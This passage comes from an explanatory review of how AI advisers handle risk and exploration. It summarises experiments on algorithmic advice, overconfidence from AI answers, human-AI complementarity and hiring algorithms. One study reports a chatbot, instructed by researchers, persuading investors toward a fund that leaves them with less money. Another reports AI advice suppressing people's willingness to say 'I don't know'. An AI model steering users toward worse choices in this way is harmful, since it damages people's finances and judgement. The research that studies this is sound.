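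The uncertain rescue saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma argues that choosing the certain one is neither irrational nor immoral. The value of money doesn't explain this caution, since each life counts equally. However, a designer might be setting the policy for 100 independent emergencies. Always choosing the uncertain rescue would then save 150 people on average, compared with 100 for the certain one. The chance of the uncertain policy saving fewer than 100 people, which would require 33 or fewer successes, is again about 1 in 2,300.

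Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Staying avoids any risk of two deaths. But over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average, while changing lanes would kill 200.

Thoma doesn't choose between the two perspectives. Following individual users' attitudes would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall, but following the designer's could make users live with decisions they would have rejected, and would give companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

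Another way to decide is to consider which policy the potential victims should prefer. Someone who expects to be one of the four accident victims, but doesn't know which, has a 25% chance of survival under the cautious policy and a 37.5% chance under the other. They should prefer the second policy however risk averse they are, because their only possible outcomes are living and dying. This is a reason to be risk neutral about the number of lives saved, at least when people don't know in advance which group they will be in.

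That reasoning doesn't carry over to people's own savings. If a million users each took Samuelson's bet once, they would almost certainly gain about $50 million between them, but about half of them would lose $100. The winners' gains wouldn't help the losers unless the users shared the money. Pooling is a good reason for an insurer or a public health service to be risk neutral, but a weaker reason to recommend a single large gamble to somebody who bears the loss alone. An AI agent that makes many small decisions for one user can pool the risks across those decisions.

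Following the user's attitude to risk is most reasonable when the user bears the consequences. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish AI agents that represent a user from agents that are tools for getting good results. A representative should choose as the user would, while a tool can follow a different strategy if it works better.

They illustrate the difference with a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings and wins. If the client cares about risk only as a means to money, they have lost nothing of value. If they also care about not taking such risks, the adviser has wronged them even though they are richer.

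Following the user's preferences about risk is harder to defend when others could get hurt. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late and whose self-driving car speeds to make sure they arrive on time. Being cautious about the passenger's schedule here means being reckless with other people's safety.

An institution's attitude to risk is a poor substitute for either. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that the law is more likely to compensate people for actual losses than for missed gains. A bank or an AI company has a reason to give overly cautious advice, because a client who loses money is more likely to sue than one who could have earned more.

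Buchak proposes that an adviser who doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, and can't find out, should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver should get the passengers' permission before driving with broken belts, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can also harm people, so a cautious default already assumes that losses matter more. They reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for three hypothetical portfolios that start with $10,000 and run from 1970 to 2014.

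| Portfolio | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The conservative default would have cost a young saver about $500,000 by the end of the period, but the aggressive one could have been much worse for somebody who needed the money during a crash. These results come from a single period in history, but they show why a default should depend on when the user will need the money. Caution makes more sense when a loss would be hard to recover from, as with the seat belts, than when the user has decades to recover.

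### One attitude in many decisions

A recommendation that is reasonable for one user may be unwise to give to millions. Pooling bets reduces risk because independent wins and losses partly cancel. If a single coin flip decided all 100 of Samuelson's bets, the average gain would still be $5,000, but the player would have a 50% chance of losing $10,000.

Even a weak correlation between the bets makes the total much riskier. The total from 100 independent bets has a standard deviation of $1,500. If every pair of bets had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about $4,950, almost as large as the average total gain. Adding more bets would help very little. With a million bets, the average result per bet would still have a standard deviation of about $47, compared with 15 cents if the bets were independent.

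Advice to buy shares creates this kind of connection, because a crash affects everyone who followed the advice. The advice can also lower the returns that later buyers can expect, because the price rises if millions of people buy the same shares. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that many risk-seeking AI agents could drive up prices and push cautious people into risks they find unacceptable. They compare these people to careful drivers who have to speed because the traffic around them is too fast.

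Users of the same model also share its mistakes, and repeating a choice many times evens out luck without correcting a wrong estimate. Suppose a rescue system estimates a 50% chance of saving three people when the true chance is 30%, and the alternative is to save one person for certain. Over 100 emergencies, the uncertain option would save 90 people on average, while the certain option would save 100.

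People's attitudes toward risk vary, which provides some protection because a few hold back while others go ahead. Language models' attitudes vary less, so widespread reliance on a few models could weaken that protection. Uniformly cautious advice could also mean that almost nobody tries a new kind of job or treatment, and then everyone loses the chance to learn whether it works.

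## How AI advice changes people's risk taking and exploration

AI advice affects people's risk taking or exploration only if they act on it, so a model's recommendations don't by themselves show what its users will do. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's recommendations. More people would own diversified share funds, and people would hold fewer shares as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. The model also recommended different shareholdings to men and women. Two thirds of that difference came from the prompts that men and women wrote, and one third from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. In experiments, people follow some advice much more readily than other advice of similar quality.

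### Ten boxes and three advisers

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested algorithmic advice on exploration with 587 people in the UK. In each task, participants made 70 choices among ten boxes. The boxes' average payoffs varied around 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and each box's payoffs varied by the same amount around its own average. Everyone played three tasks alone. In the next three, one group continued alone, while the other groups saw a yellow square around the box an algorithm recommended. Participants made the final choice and earned a bonus based on their points.

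The algorithm learned from each participant's results and added an uncertainty bonus to its estimates. The three advisers differed only in φ, the weight on that bonus. In simulations that followed every recommendation, the exploitative and explorative advisers both earned about 61 points per choice, and the balanced one earned about 62. The table shows the results for human participants.

| Adviser | φ | Switches between boxes per task | Points per choice | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Rated helpfulness, 0 to 1 |
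|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.3 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 14.6 | 60.4 | 57 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 54 | 0.65 |
| Explorative | 3.3 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 35 | 0.45 |

The exploitative and balanced advisers clearly raised rewards. The explorative adviser's gain of 1.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but rewards did not differ significantly among the three advised groups either. People followed explorative advice much less often, but the experiment doesn't show that the advice was worse.

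Advice reduced exploration overall. People with the exploitative or balanced adviser switched boxes less than people without advice, while the explorative adviser did not significantly increase switching. People with advice also behaved more alike, with a standard deviation in the number of switches between 10.6 and 13.4 in the three groups with advice, compared with 17.9 in the group without it. In the journal version of the study, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) warn that advice can make behaviour less diverse if people ignore explorative recommendations and accept those that reinforce what they already do.

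### Why good exploratory advice can look incompetent

The explorative adviser gives an unopened box a score of 50 + 3.3 × 10 = 83. A box opened once beats that score only if it paid at least 70 points, which happens about one time in twelve. So after the participant opens a new box, this adviser usually recommends another unopened one. The exploitative adviser gives an unopened box a score of 54, so it recommends staying with the first box if that box paid 53 or more.

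Suppose the first box gave 65 points. The best estimate of its average is 57.5, because a single high payoff is partly luck. An unopened box has an expected payoff of 50, so trying one means giving up 7.5 points on average. The new box will look better than the first only if it gives more than 65, about one time in seven, so someone who follows the advice will usually be disappointed.

The advice can still be good, because a person who finds a better box can keep choosing it. If these were the only two boxes, trying the new one would add an average of about 0.5 points to each later choice, which would make up for the average initial loss after about 15 choices.

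Bao and colleagues suggest that participants saw steady recommendations as a sign of expertise and changing ones as random. The helpfulness ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Ignoring the explorative adviser can also make it look worse. A box keeps its score of 83 until somebody opens it, so the adviser keeps recommending boxes that the participant has already rejected. Bao and colleagues found that recommendations looked more exploratory than they would have if participants had followed them, especially when the adviser was more exploratory than the participant. But Danwitz and colleagues report that people resisted explorative advice whether or not they had ignored the recommendation before, so repetition can't fully explain the resistance.

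Some of the resistance was reasonable, because the adviser's φ stayed at 3.3 throughout. It could therefore recommend an unfamiliar box even on the last choice, when the information was no longer useful.

Telling people that an algorithm is still learning may make them more patient with it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled as "learning". The label emphasized that the algorithm's predictions were becoming more accurate, so it might not help when an algorithm deliberately recommends an option likely to disappoint.

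### Steady advice or similar advice

Bao and colleagues found that people were most willing to follow an adviser that explored less than they did. The researchers had expected that people might instead prefer an adviser whose taste for exploration matched their own.

How often the adviser changed its recommendation seemed to matter more than similarity. Adding this to the model raised the share of variation explained from 55% to 81%. Among people who explored less than their adviser, it also cut the estimated effect of the mismatch by about four fifths. But participants' choices influenced what the adviser recommended next, so this analysis can't prove that steadiness caused people to follow the advice. The random assignment of advisers is stronger evidence that a low φ leads to more matches, but advice from a low-φ adviser is not only steadier. It also gives up less in the short run and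 is closer to what many people would have chosen anyway.

Participants who explored the most when playing alone improved the most with advice. Some might have improved without it, because even the group without advice switched less with practice, from 32.0 switches per task to 22.3.

An earlier experiment found more support for matching advisers to people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 rounds, both alone and with each of four algorithms as advisers. The table shows each algorithm's average regret when it played alone; people playing alone averaged 23.

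| Adviser | How it chooses | Regret when playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | Adds an uncertainty bonus | 23 |
| Horizon-aware UCB | Shrinks the bonus to zero by the last round | 22 |
| Mostly greedy | Picks at random 10% of the time | 36 |
| Mostly random | Picks at random 90% of the time | 40 |

People advised by the horizon-aware algorithm did better than either they or the algorithm did alone. Their regret was about 6 points lower than with advice from ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms differed by only 1 point when playing alone. The mostly greedy algorithm did much worse than UCB when each played alone, but people did about equally well with advice from either. An algorithm's own score therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will help someone else. None of these algorithms predicted how a person would respond to its suggestions, which Pandya and colleagues left for future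 work.

Participants picked a machine, saw the adviser's suggestion and could then change their choice. They switched to the suggested machine only about once in 30 rounds, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. People took an average of 5.4 rounds to choose a machine that the horizon-aware adviser would have suggested when they played alone, and fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. Counting only immediate switches would have missed most of this influence.

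Pandya and colleagues also divided participants by how they explored when alone. Of the 21 who explored early and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware adviser, which behaves similarly. Of the 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, 16% got their best score with that adviser and 39% with the mostly greedy one. But the researchers sorted people into these groups by hand, and a personal best can reflect luck. The second group's average regret was about the same with both advisers.

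Bao and colleagues provide stronger evidence on similarity because they tested far more people and measured each person's exploration over three separate tasks. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since people could be more willing to follow a steady adviser but still score best with one that explores as they do.

The gains may also fade once the advice stops. In *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had people decide when and how much to charge a vehicle along a route with unpredictable traffic. Precise numerical advice helped most while people had it, but broad advice could leave them better prepared to make decisions without advice in a different environment.

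### Whether AI makes people take more risks

There is much less direct evidence on risk taking. Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, report that people became less risk averse when playing alongside autonomous agents. Players on a network swapped places with neighbours to form groups of the same colour. The researchers inferred risk aversion from how rarely people agreed to swap when they were in a large group, since they could lose points by leaving it. People accepted swaps more readily when agents were in the game.

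The study is weak evidence about AI advice because it had only 30 volunteers and the agents were fellow players, not advisers. The volunteers didn't know agents were present. They had also played the all-human games first, so experience could explain some of the change. Their overall rate of sending and accepting requests did not differ significantly between the all-human and mixed games.

*AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's dissertation (Bagnari de Seabra, 2024), came closer to testing advice. In the experiment, 138 people played two rounds of a task in which they decided how many cards to turn over. Each card earned a reward, but turning over a hidden bomb wiped out the winnings. Some participants could consult a chatbot. Of these, 28% behaved as if they were risk neutral, compared with 6% of those without the chatbot. After a bad first round, only the people without the chatbot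 became more cautious.

Bagnari de Seabra suggests that people may feel less responsible for a loss when they share the decision with AI. But participants may instead have followed the chatbot's calculation, since a chatbot can easily work out that a risk-neutral player turns over half the cards. The effect was also clearest in the second round and depended on how the first had gone, so a larger study would need to confirm it.

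None of these studies compared people advised by a cautious model with people advised by a bold one, so it is unclear how much the differences between models' risk attitudes affect their users' risk taking.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

AI can also lead people to take more risks by making them overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

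The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored chatbot answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Added confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
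| Reminders of the stakes, no ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

People were somewhat more careful with the AI when they had money at stake. In the experiment with reminders, for example, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes. But the stakes did not significantly change how much AI access reduced willingness to decline.

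When money is at stake, declining to answer is the safe option, and answering is a gamble that makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

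This doesn't show that AI made people less risk-averse. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI advice and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5. If that rating reflected how likely they thought they were to be right, they would have expected to gain about 4.7 cents on average by answering. Even a risk-averse person might accept that gamble. Advice that corrected their confidence could change their behaviour without changing their attitude to risk.

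The experiments also can't show that people should decline more often when they use AI in everyday life. The advice in the experiments was almost always wrong, but participants may reasonably have expected it to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether advice that is usually correct reduces declining as much.

### Advice that promotes the worse option

*AI advice can lead people into a mistake even when the better choice doesn't depend on their attitude to risk.* Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) showed this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, with an experiment at the University of Bayreuth that used two virtual funds tracking the same index. Participants invested a fixed amount in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units, A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 =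 43.7 and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before any growth or loss. Since the funds grow or shrink by the same proportion, A is better for this person whatever the market does. B is better for anyone investing 67 units or more.

Participants chose between two funds, and 63.7% of those who received no advice chose the better one. Others chatted with GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers randomly decided which fund the chatbot would promote, and paid human advisers a commission for selling one fund or the other. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

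| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with neutral label | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than untrained people in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received their advice. Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not significantly change the chatbot's influence.

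Investors' ability to choose well on their own did little to protect them from the chatbot's influence. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. When the researchers asked the chatbot to identify the better fund, it did so in 99% of test cases.

Investors decided how much to put in the fund before they received advice, so these results measure the quality of their choices, not their risk taking. They show that a chatbot can strongly influence a financial decision, but not that it can persuade someone to invest more in shares.

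People may also respond differently when a human passes on AI advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Li, Bauer and Hinz worked with a large German savings bank that gave customers advice either from AI alone or from AI and a banker who had the final say. HEC Paris reports that customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved because they felt more comfortable with the decision. This is consistent with the Bayreuth result because the bankers worked with the AI's recommendations, while the human advisers in Bayreuth had to argue for their own advice.

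### Learning from delayed results

Advice is harder to judge when its results emerge only after several decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a seven-minute naval strategy game. Every minute, players decided how to divide five aircraft between attack and defence. One RL agent advised on attack and another on defence. Each decision affected the next situation players faced.

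After heavy losses, players shifted towards more defensive strategies than after large wins. They often corrected the wrong decision, though the shift could look like growing risk aversion. Their scores depended mainly on when they sent out defenders, and they scored better when they waited and sent them out gradually. The defence agent recommended sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack, although delaying the attack had less effect on the score.

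Parakh and Feigh conclude that delayed results and multiple AI advisers can amplify human biases. Their data show the misplaced corrections, but not whether AI made them more common, because every player had both advisers. The shift towards defence was statistically significant when the analysis covered only large wins and losses (p = 0.043), but not when it included milder results. Testing for amplification would require people to play the same game with no adviser, with one and with two.

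## How to design decision support that adds to human judgement

A tool that copies its user's judgement can save time, but it also repeats the user's mistakes. To add to that judgement, it must sometimes be right when the user is wrong, and somebody has to recognize when that happens, which is often harder.

### What a second opinion can add

Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and an AI gets 80% right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so at least one of them is right 94% of the time. If the AI errs only on questions the person also gets wrong, at least one of them is right 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone. The table shows both cases for 100 questions.

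| Result | Independent errors | Every AI error is also a human error |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 0 |
| Neither right | 6 | 20 |

Training an AI to imitate people makes its errors overlap more with theirs. A perfect copy of this person would be wrong on the same 30 questions, so consulting it would change nothing. A less accurate AI can be the better partner if its errors are independent of the person's. If it is right 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of them is right rises to 92.5%.

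These figures are upper limits, however. With independent errors, the person and the 80% AI disagree on 38 of the 100 questions, and somebody has to choose between their answers. Always choosing the AI's answer gives 80 right answers, and tossing a coin gives 75. To beat the AI, the person has to choose the right answer in at least 25 of the 38 disagreements.

A group of three or more can settle disagreements by majority vote, which one person working with one AI cannot do. If two people are each right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 82.6% of the time, provided all the errors are independent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. People and AI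 models made systematically different errors, which partly cancelled out.

All of this assumes that each question has a correct answer, but a choice between a sure $8 and a 50% chance of $20 has no answer that is right for everyone. An AI may know more than the user about the odds, the fees and the arithmetic, but it can't know better than the user how much a loss would matter to them. Decision support for risky choices can therefore correct the user's factual errors and let the user decide how much risk to take.

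### Why pairs fall short of the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

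The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This gap may be slightly exaggerated, because chance is more likely to have inflated the higher of two measured scores. Excluding the outlying experiments reduced the gap to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

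In the 2024 analysis, how well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was better at the task alone. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

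They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent and people kept every answer the AI agreed with, they must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of disagreements about birds, but only about 60% of those about reviews, where they needed 69% to match the AI.

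In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether measured against people alone or against the better partner. That pattern supports having the AI estimate the odds and the user decide how much risk to accept. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with a division of labour may differ from the others in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

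### Narrowing the options

With another approach, people don't have to decide when to trust the AI. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that hides the options an AI rates poorly and lets the person choose among the rest. The researchers tested it with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire.

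The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile while the fire spread at random from the others. An RL agent scored every burning tile, and the tool rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0. Players could choose only tiles within a set distance, ε, of the best score. This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-greedy exploration. If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves the first two. An ε of 0 leaves only the AI's choice, and an ε of 1 leaves all four. The tool also raised the scores slightly at random, so tiles near the cut-off sometimes stayed available.

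At the best setting, with ε at about 0.1, players using the tool earned 29.65% more reward than people without it and 2.31% more than the AI alone. The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so they lost about 30% and 2% fewer tiles, respectively. The settings range from the AI alone to the person alone, so the best one should do at least as well as either on average.

To find the best setting of ε, Straitouri and colleagues treat each value as an arm in a bandit task. They test values across the whole range on real players, then focus on the most promising part. They measured the best setting's benefit on the same games they used to choose it, which may exaggerate its small margin over the AI.

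However, players can't pick a hidden option even when the AI has misjudged it. This is a bigger problem for risky choices, because an AI's ranking of investments or careers depends partly on its own attitude to risk. A safer rule would hide only options that are worse whatever the user's attitude to risk. In the Bayreuth experiment on fund fees, for example, a tool could have hidden the fund that was certain to leave the investor with less. Unfamiliar options should also stay visible, since they may score low only because nobody has tried them.

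### Learning when to help

A tool can also vary how much help it gives. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an RL agent to do this. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as yoga or running for somebody who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the agent could do one of four things:

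- give no help
- give a relevant fact without a recommendation
- give a recommendation with a reason
- offer a recommendation that appeared only if the participant clicked for it

The researchers trained the agent on data from 142 people who had received the four kinds of help largely at random. It took into account the type of question, how well the person had done so far, and how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. The researchers then tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people gave more correct answers with the agent trained for accuracy than with a tool that always gave a recommendation and a reason.

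The clearest case of complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, came from people in the first experiment who enjoyed demanding thinking. They scored 59% alone and 75% with the agent's support, while the AI's recommendations were right 71.4% of the time. The paper reports that the margin over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but it was only 3.6 percentage points, and the standard error of the score with support was 3 points.

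The researchers also gave the agent information that no real system would have, namely whether each recommendation was right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later manuscript of the study, acknowledges that this is unrealistic. With that information, the agent could have shown only correct recommendations. If people had followed all of them and scored their usual 59% on the remaining questions, they would have been right 88% of the time. A real tool can only estimate its own reliability, so it would probably improve people's accuracy less.

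Answering better with support also didn't mean that people did better later without it. The researchers trained a second agent to improve people's skill, but people who used it outscored those who used the accuracy agent on a later unaided test only in the first experiment, and only among those who got less enjoyment from demanding thinking. Harvard's engineering school reports Buçinca's warning that laws requiring human oversight of AI tend to be based on the assumption that adding a person will reduce errors, but whether it does depends on how the person and the AI work together.

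A tool must also predict what users will do after they accept or reject its advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, show that always suggesting the best action can leave users worse off than no help. Suppose a two-step plan is worth 10 if the user completes it and nothing otherwise, while a simpler plan is worth 6. If the user accepts the first step but takes the second only half the time, the two-step plan yields 5 on average, less than the simpler plan. Their method estimates which suggestions a user will accept and what the user will do otherwise, although the evidence comes from a simplified environment.

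### Choosing some options in order to learn

An AI trained on past decisions can inherit gaps in what people have tried. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 job applications to a large American company. Recruiters had rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview, so the company never learned how most of them would have done.

The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One selected the applicants most likely to get and accept a job offer if interviewed. The other, a UCB algorithm, added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance of success, one based on 1,000 similar interviews and the other on 20. The standard errors are about 1 and 7 percentage points. With a bonus of one standard error, the scores are 11% and 17%, so the UCB algorithm would interview the second applicant.

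| Selection method | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prediction only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Prediction with an exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms found more people the company would hire, but only the one with the bonus also widened the range of people considered. The bonus appears to have lowered immediate success from 32% to 27%, but it would let the company learn about applicants it had rarely interviewed. The 2020 working paper, also titled *Hiring as Exploration*, reports that exploring algorithms were better at detecting simulated changes in applicants' prospects.

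The researchers also built a model that imitated the recruiters. It was fairly good at predicting whom they would interview but poor at finding people the company would hire. Among interviewed applicants on whom this model and the prediction-only algorithm disagreed, the company had hired 5% to 7% of the imitation model's picks, compared with 17% to 19% of the prediction-only algorithm's.

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates. Nobody knows how applicants without an interview would have done, so the researchers inferred it from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed strengths that weren't in the data. However, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the strictest recruiters did not choose better candidates, which suggests they had not. The study used old records, so it doesn't show how recruiters would respond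 to the algorithms' suggestions. It also defines success as meeting the company's own hiring standards, which may differ from doing the job well.

### Estimating a user's attitude to risk

A tool that leaves the attitude to risk to the user has to find out what that attitude is, and the most direct way is to ask. Suppose a user finds a sure $8 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $20. If they value x dollars at x^a, then a is about 0.76, and a 25% chance of $20 should be worth $3.20 to them. If they mistakenly mark $7, one row away in the list of sure amounts, a falls to 0.66 and the prediction to $2.45. Because one slip can change the prediction this much, a tool should ask several questions in different formats. General questions about willingness to take risks are also worth including, because the answers tend to be more stable than lottery choices.

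Another way is to infer the attitude from past choices. The software looks for the value of a that makes the person's choices most likely, along with a second number for how consistent the choices are. This requires no questions, but it can mistake an error for a preference. Two people could both value the $20 ticket at $8 for different reasons:

- One knows that the chance of winning is 50% and dislikes the risk.
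- The other is risk neutral but thinks the chance is only 40%, so the ticket seems to be worth 0.4 × $20 = $8.

Both would take a sure $9 over the ticket, so software based only on their choices would give them the same risk setting. But if they learned the true odds, the second person would value the ticket at $10 and choose it, while the first would still prefer the $9. A good adviser would correct the second person's belief and accept the first person's caution. Inertia can also be mistaken for a risk preference, as when workers never move their savings out of a default fund.

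Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach to sequences of decisions. It infers the goal that would best explain a person's actions, which requires assumptions about what the person knew and how well they planned. Liu, Wu and Liu applied it to the Beijing students who played the balloon task. Assuming that those students knew the odds would make their lack of information look like extreme risk aversion, and an adviser trained on the result would keep telling them to stop early.

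Past choices are therefore better used as a first guess than as a final setting. The tool can show what that guess implies for the current decision, give the odds, and ask whether the user agrees. A second look can reveal mistakes, as it did for Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, but it takes time.

### What to show the user

A recommendation such as "choose the safer fund" combines a forecast with an attitude to risk. A user who disagrees can't tell whether they are rejecting the forecast or the attitude, so a tool should show the odds and the spread of results separately before making a recommendation. The two funds from the comparison of Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 can serve as an example, assuming their returns follow a bell curve.

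| Fund | Average yearly return | Chance of losing money in a year | Loss in the worst 1 year in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 27% | At least 10% |
| Second | 10% | 37% | At least 39% |

The two models would choose different funds, but a user could decide from this table without relying on either model's attitude to risk. A standard format should also make the advice more consistent, since standardizing how probabilities were presented greatly reduced the effect of gain and loss wording on language models.

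The drawbacks are that the user has to put in more effort, and that precise figures can give false confidence if the forecast is poor. *AI help me think but for myself* found a similar trade-off in an investment task. An AI that built on people's own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes than one that made recommendations, but the recommending AI offered more new ideas and took less mental effort to use.

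Suggestions meant for learning need a label, because people are reluctant to follow exploratory advice that looks like a mistake. The label could give the likely short-term loss, what the user might learn, and how long that knowledge would be useful. For somebody considering a career change, it might read: "This course will probably take up a month of your free time. You will find out whether you like the work before you give up your job." The studies of algorithms labelled as "learning" offer only indirect support for such labels, which may also lead some users to decline useful experiments. The tool should stop exploring when too few decisions remain to use the result, as Pandya and colleagues' most helpful adviser did.

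The user should also be able to see and change the tool's risk setting without changing its forecasts. Otherwise, switching models, such as from Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 5, could alter the advice without anyone deciding that it should. Okada and colleagues' personas suggest that stating the risk attitude directly is likely to work better than leaving the model to infer it from clues. Designers would need to check that each setting changes the advice by the intended amount.

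A visible setting also has drawbacks. Users may choose it carelessly or change it in a panic after a loss, so a tool could prompt them the next day to confirm a sudden change. Designers also need to limit the setting when other people would bear the consequences.

### Testing the pair

Pandya and colleagues' experiment showed that an algorithm's own score is a poor guide to how much it will help people. A proper test therefore compares people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same decisions. Otherwise, evaluators could miss that people decide worse with the advice than without it, or that they add nothing to what the AI achieves alone.

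Small improvements in decisions take large tests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, researchers need about 6,000 independent decisions in each group. Online games make tests of this size affordable, and the whole wildfire study cost £5,280. Tests with doctors or financial advisers would cost far more, and designers would have to repeat them when a new model changed the advice.

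Risky choices should also be scored differently from questions with correct answers, because ranking users by average payoff would treat every cautious choice as an error. A fairer test would check whether people understood the odds, avoided options that were worse regardless of their attitude to risk, and kept to their choice after seeing the full range of results. For exploration, the test should run long enough for early discoveries to improve later choices. The test should also include some wrong advice, because people who can spot a bad recommendation are most likely to improve on the AI.

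### Where imitation is the right aim

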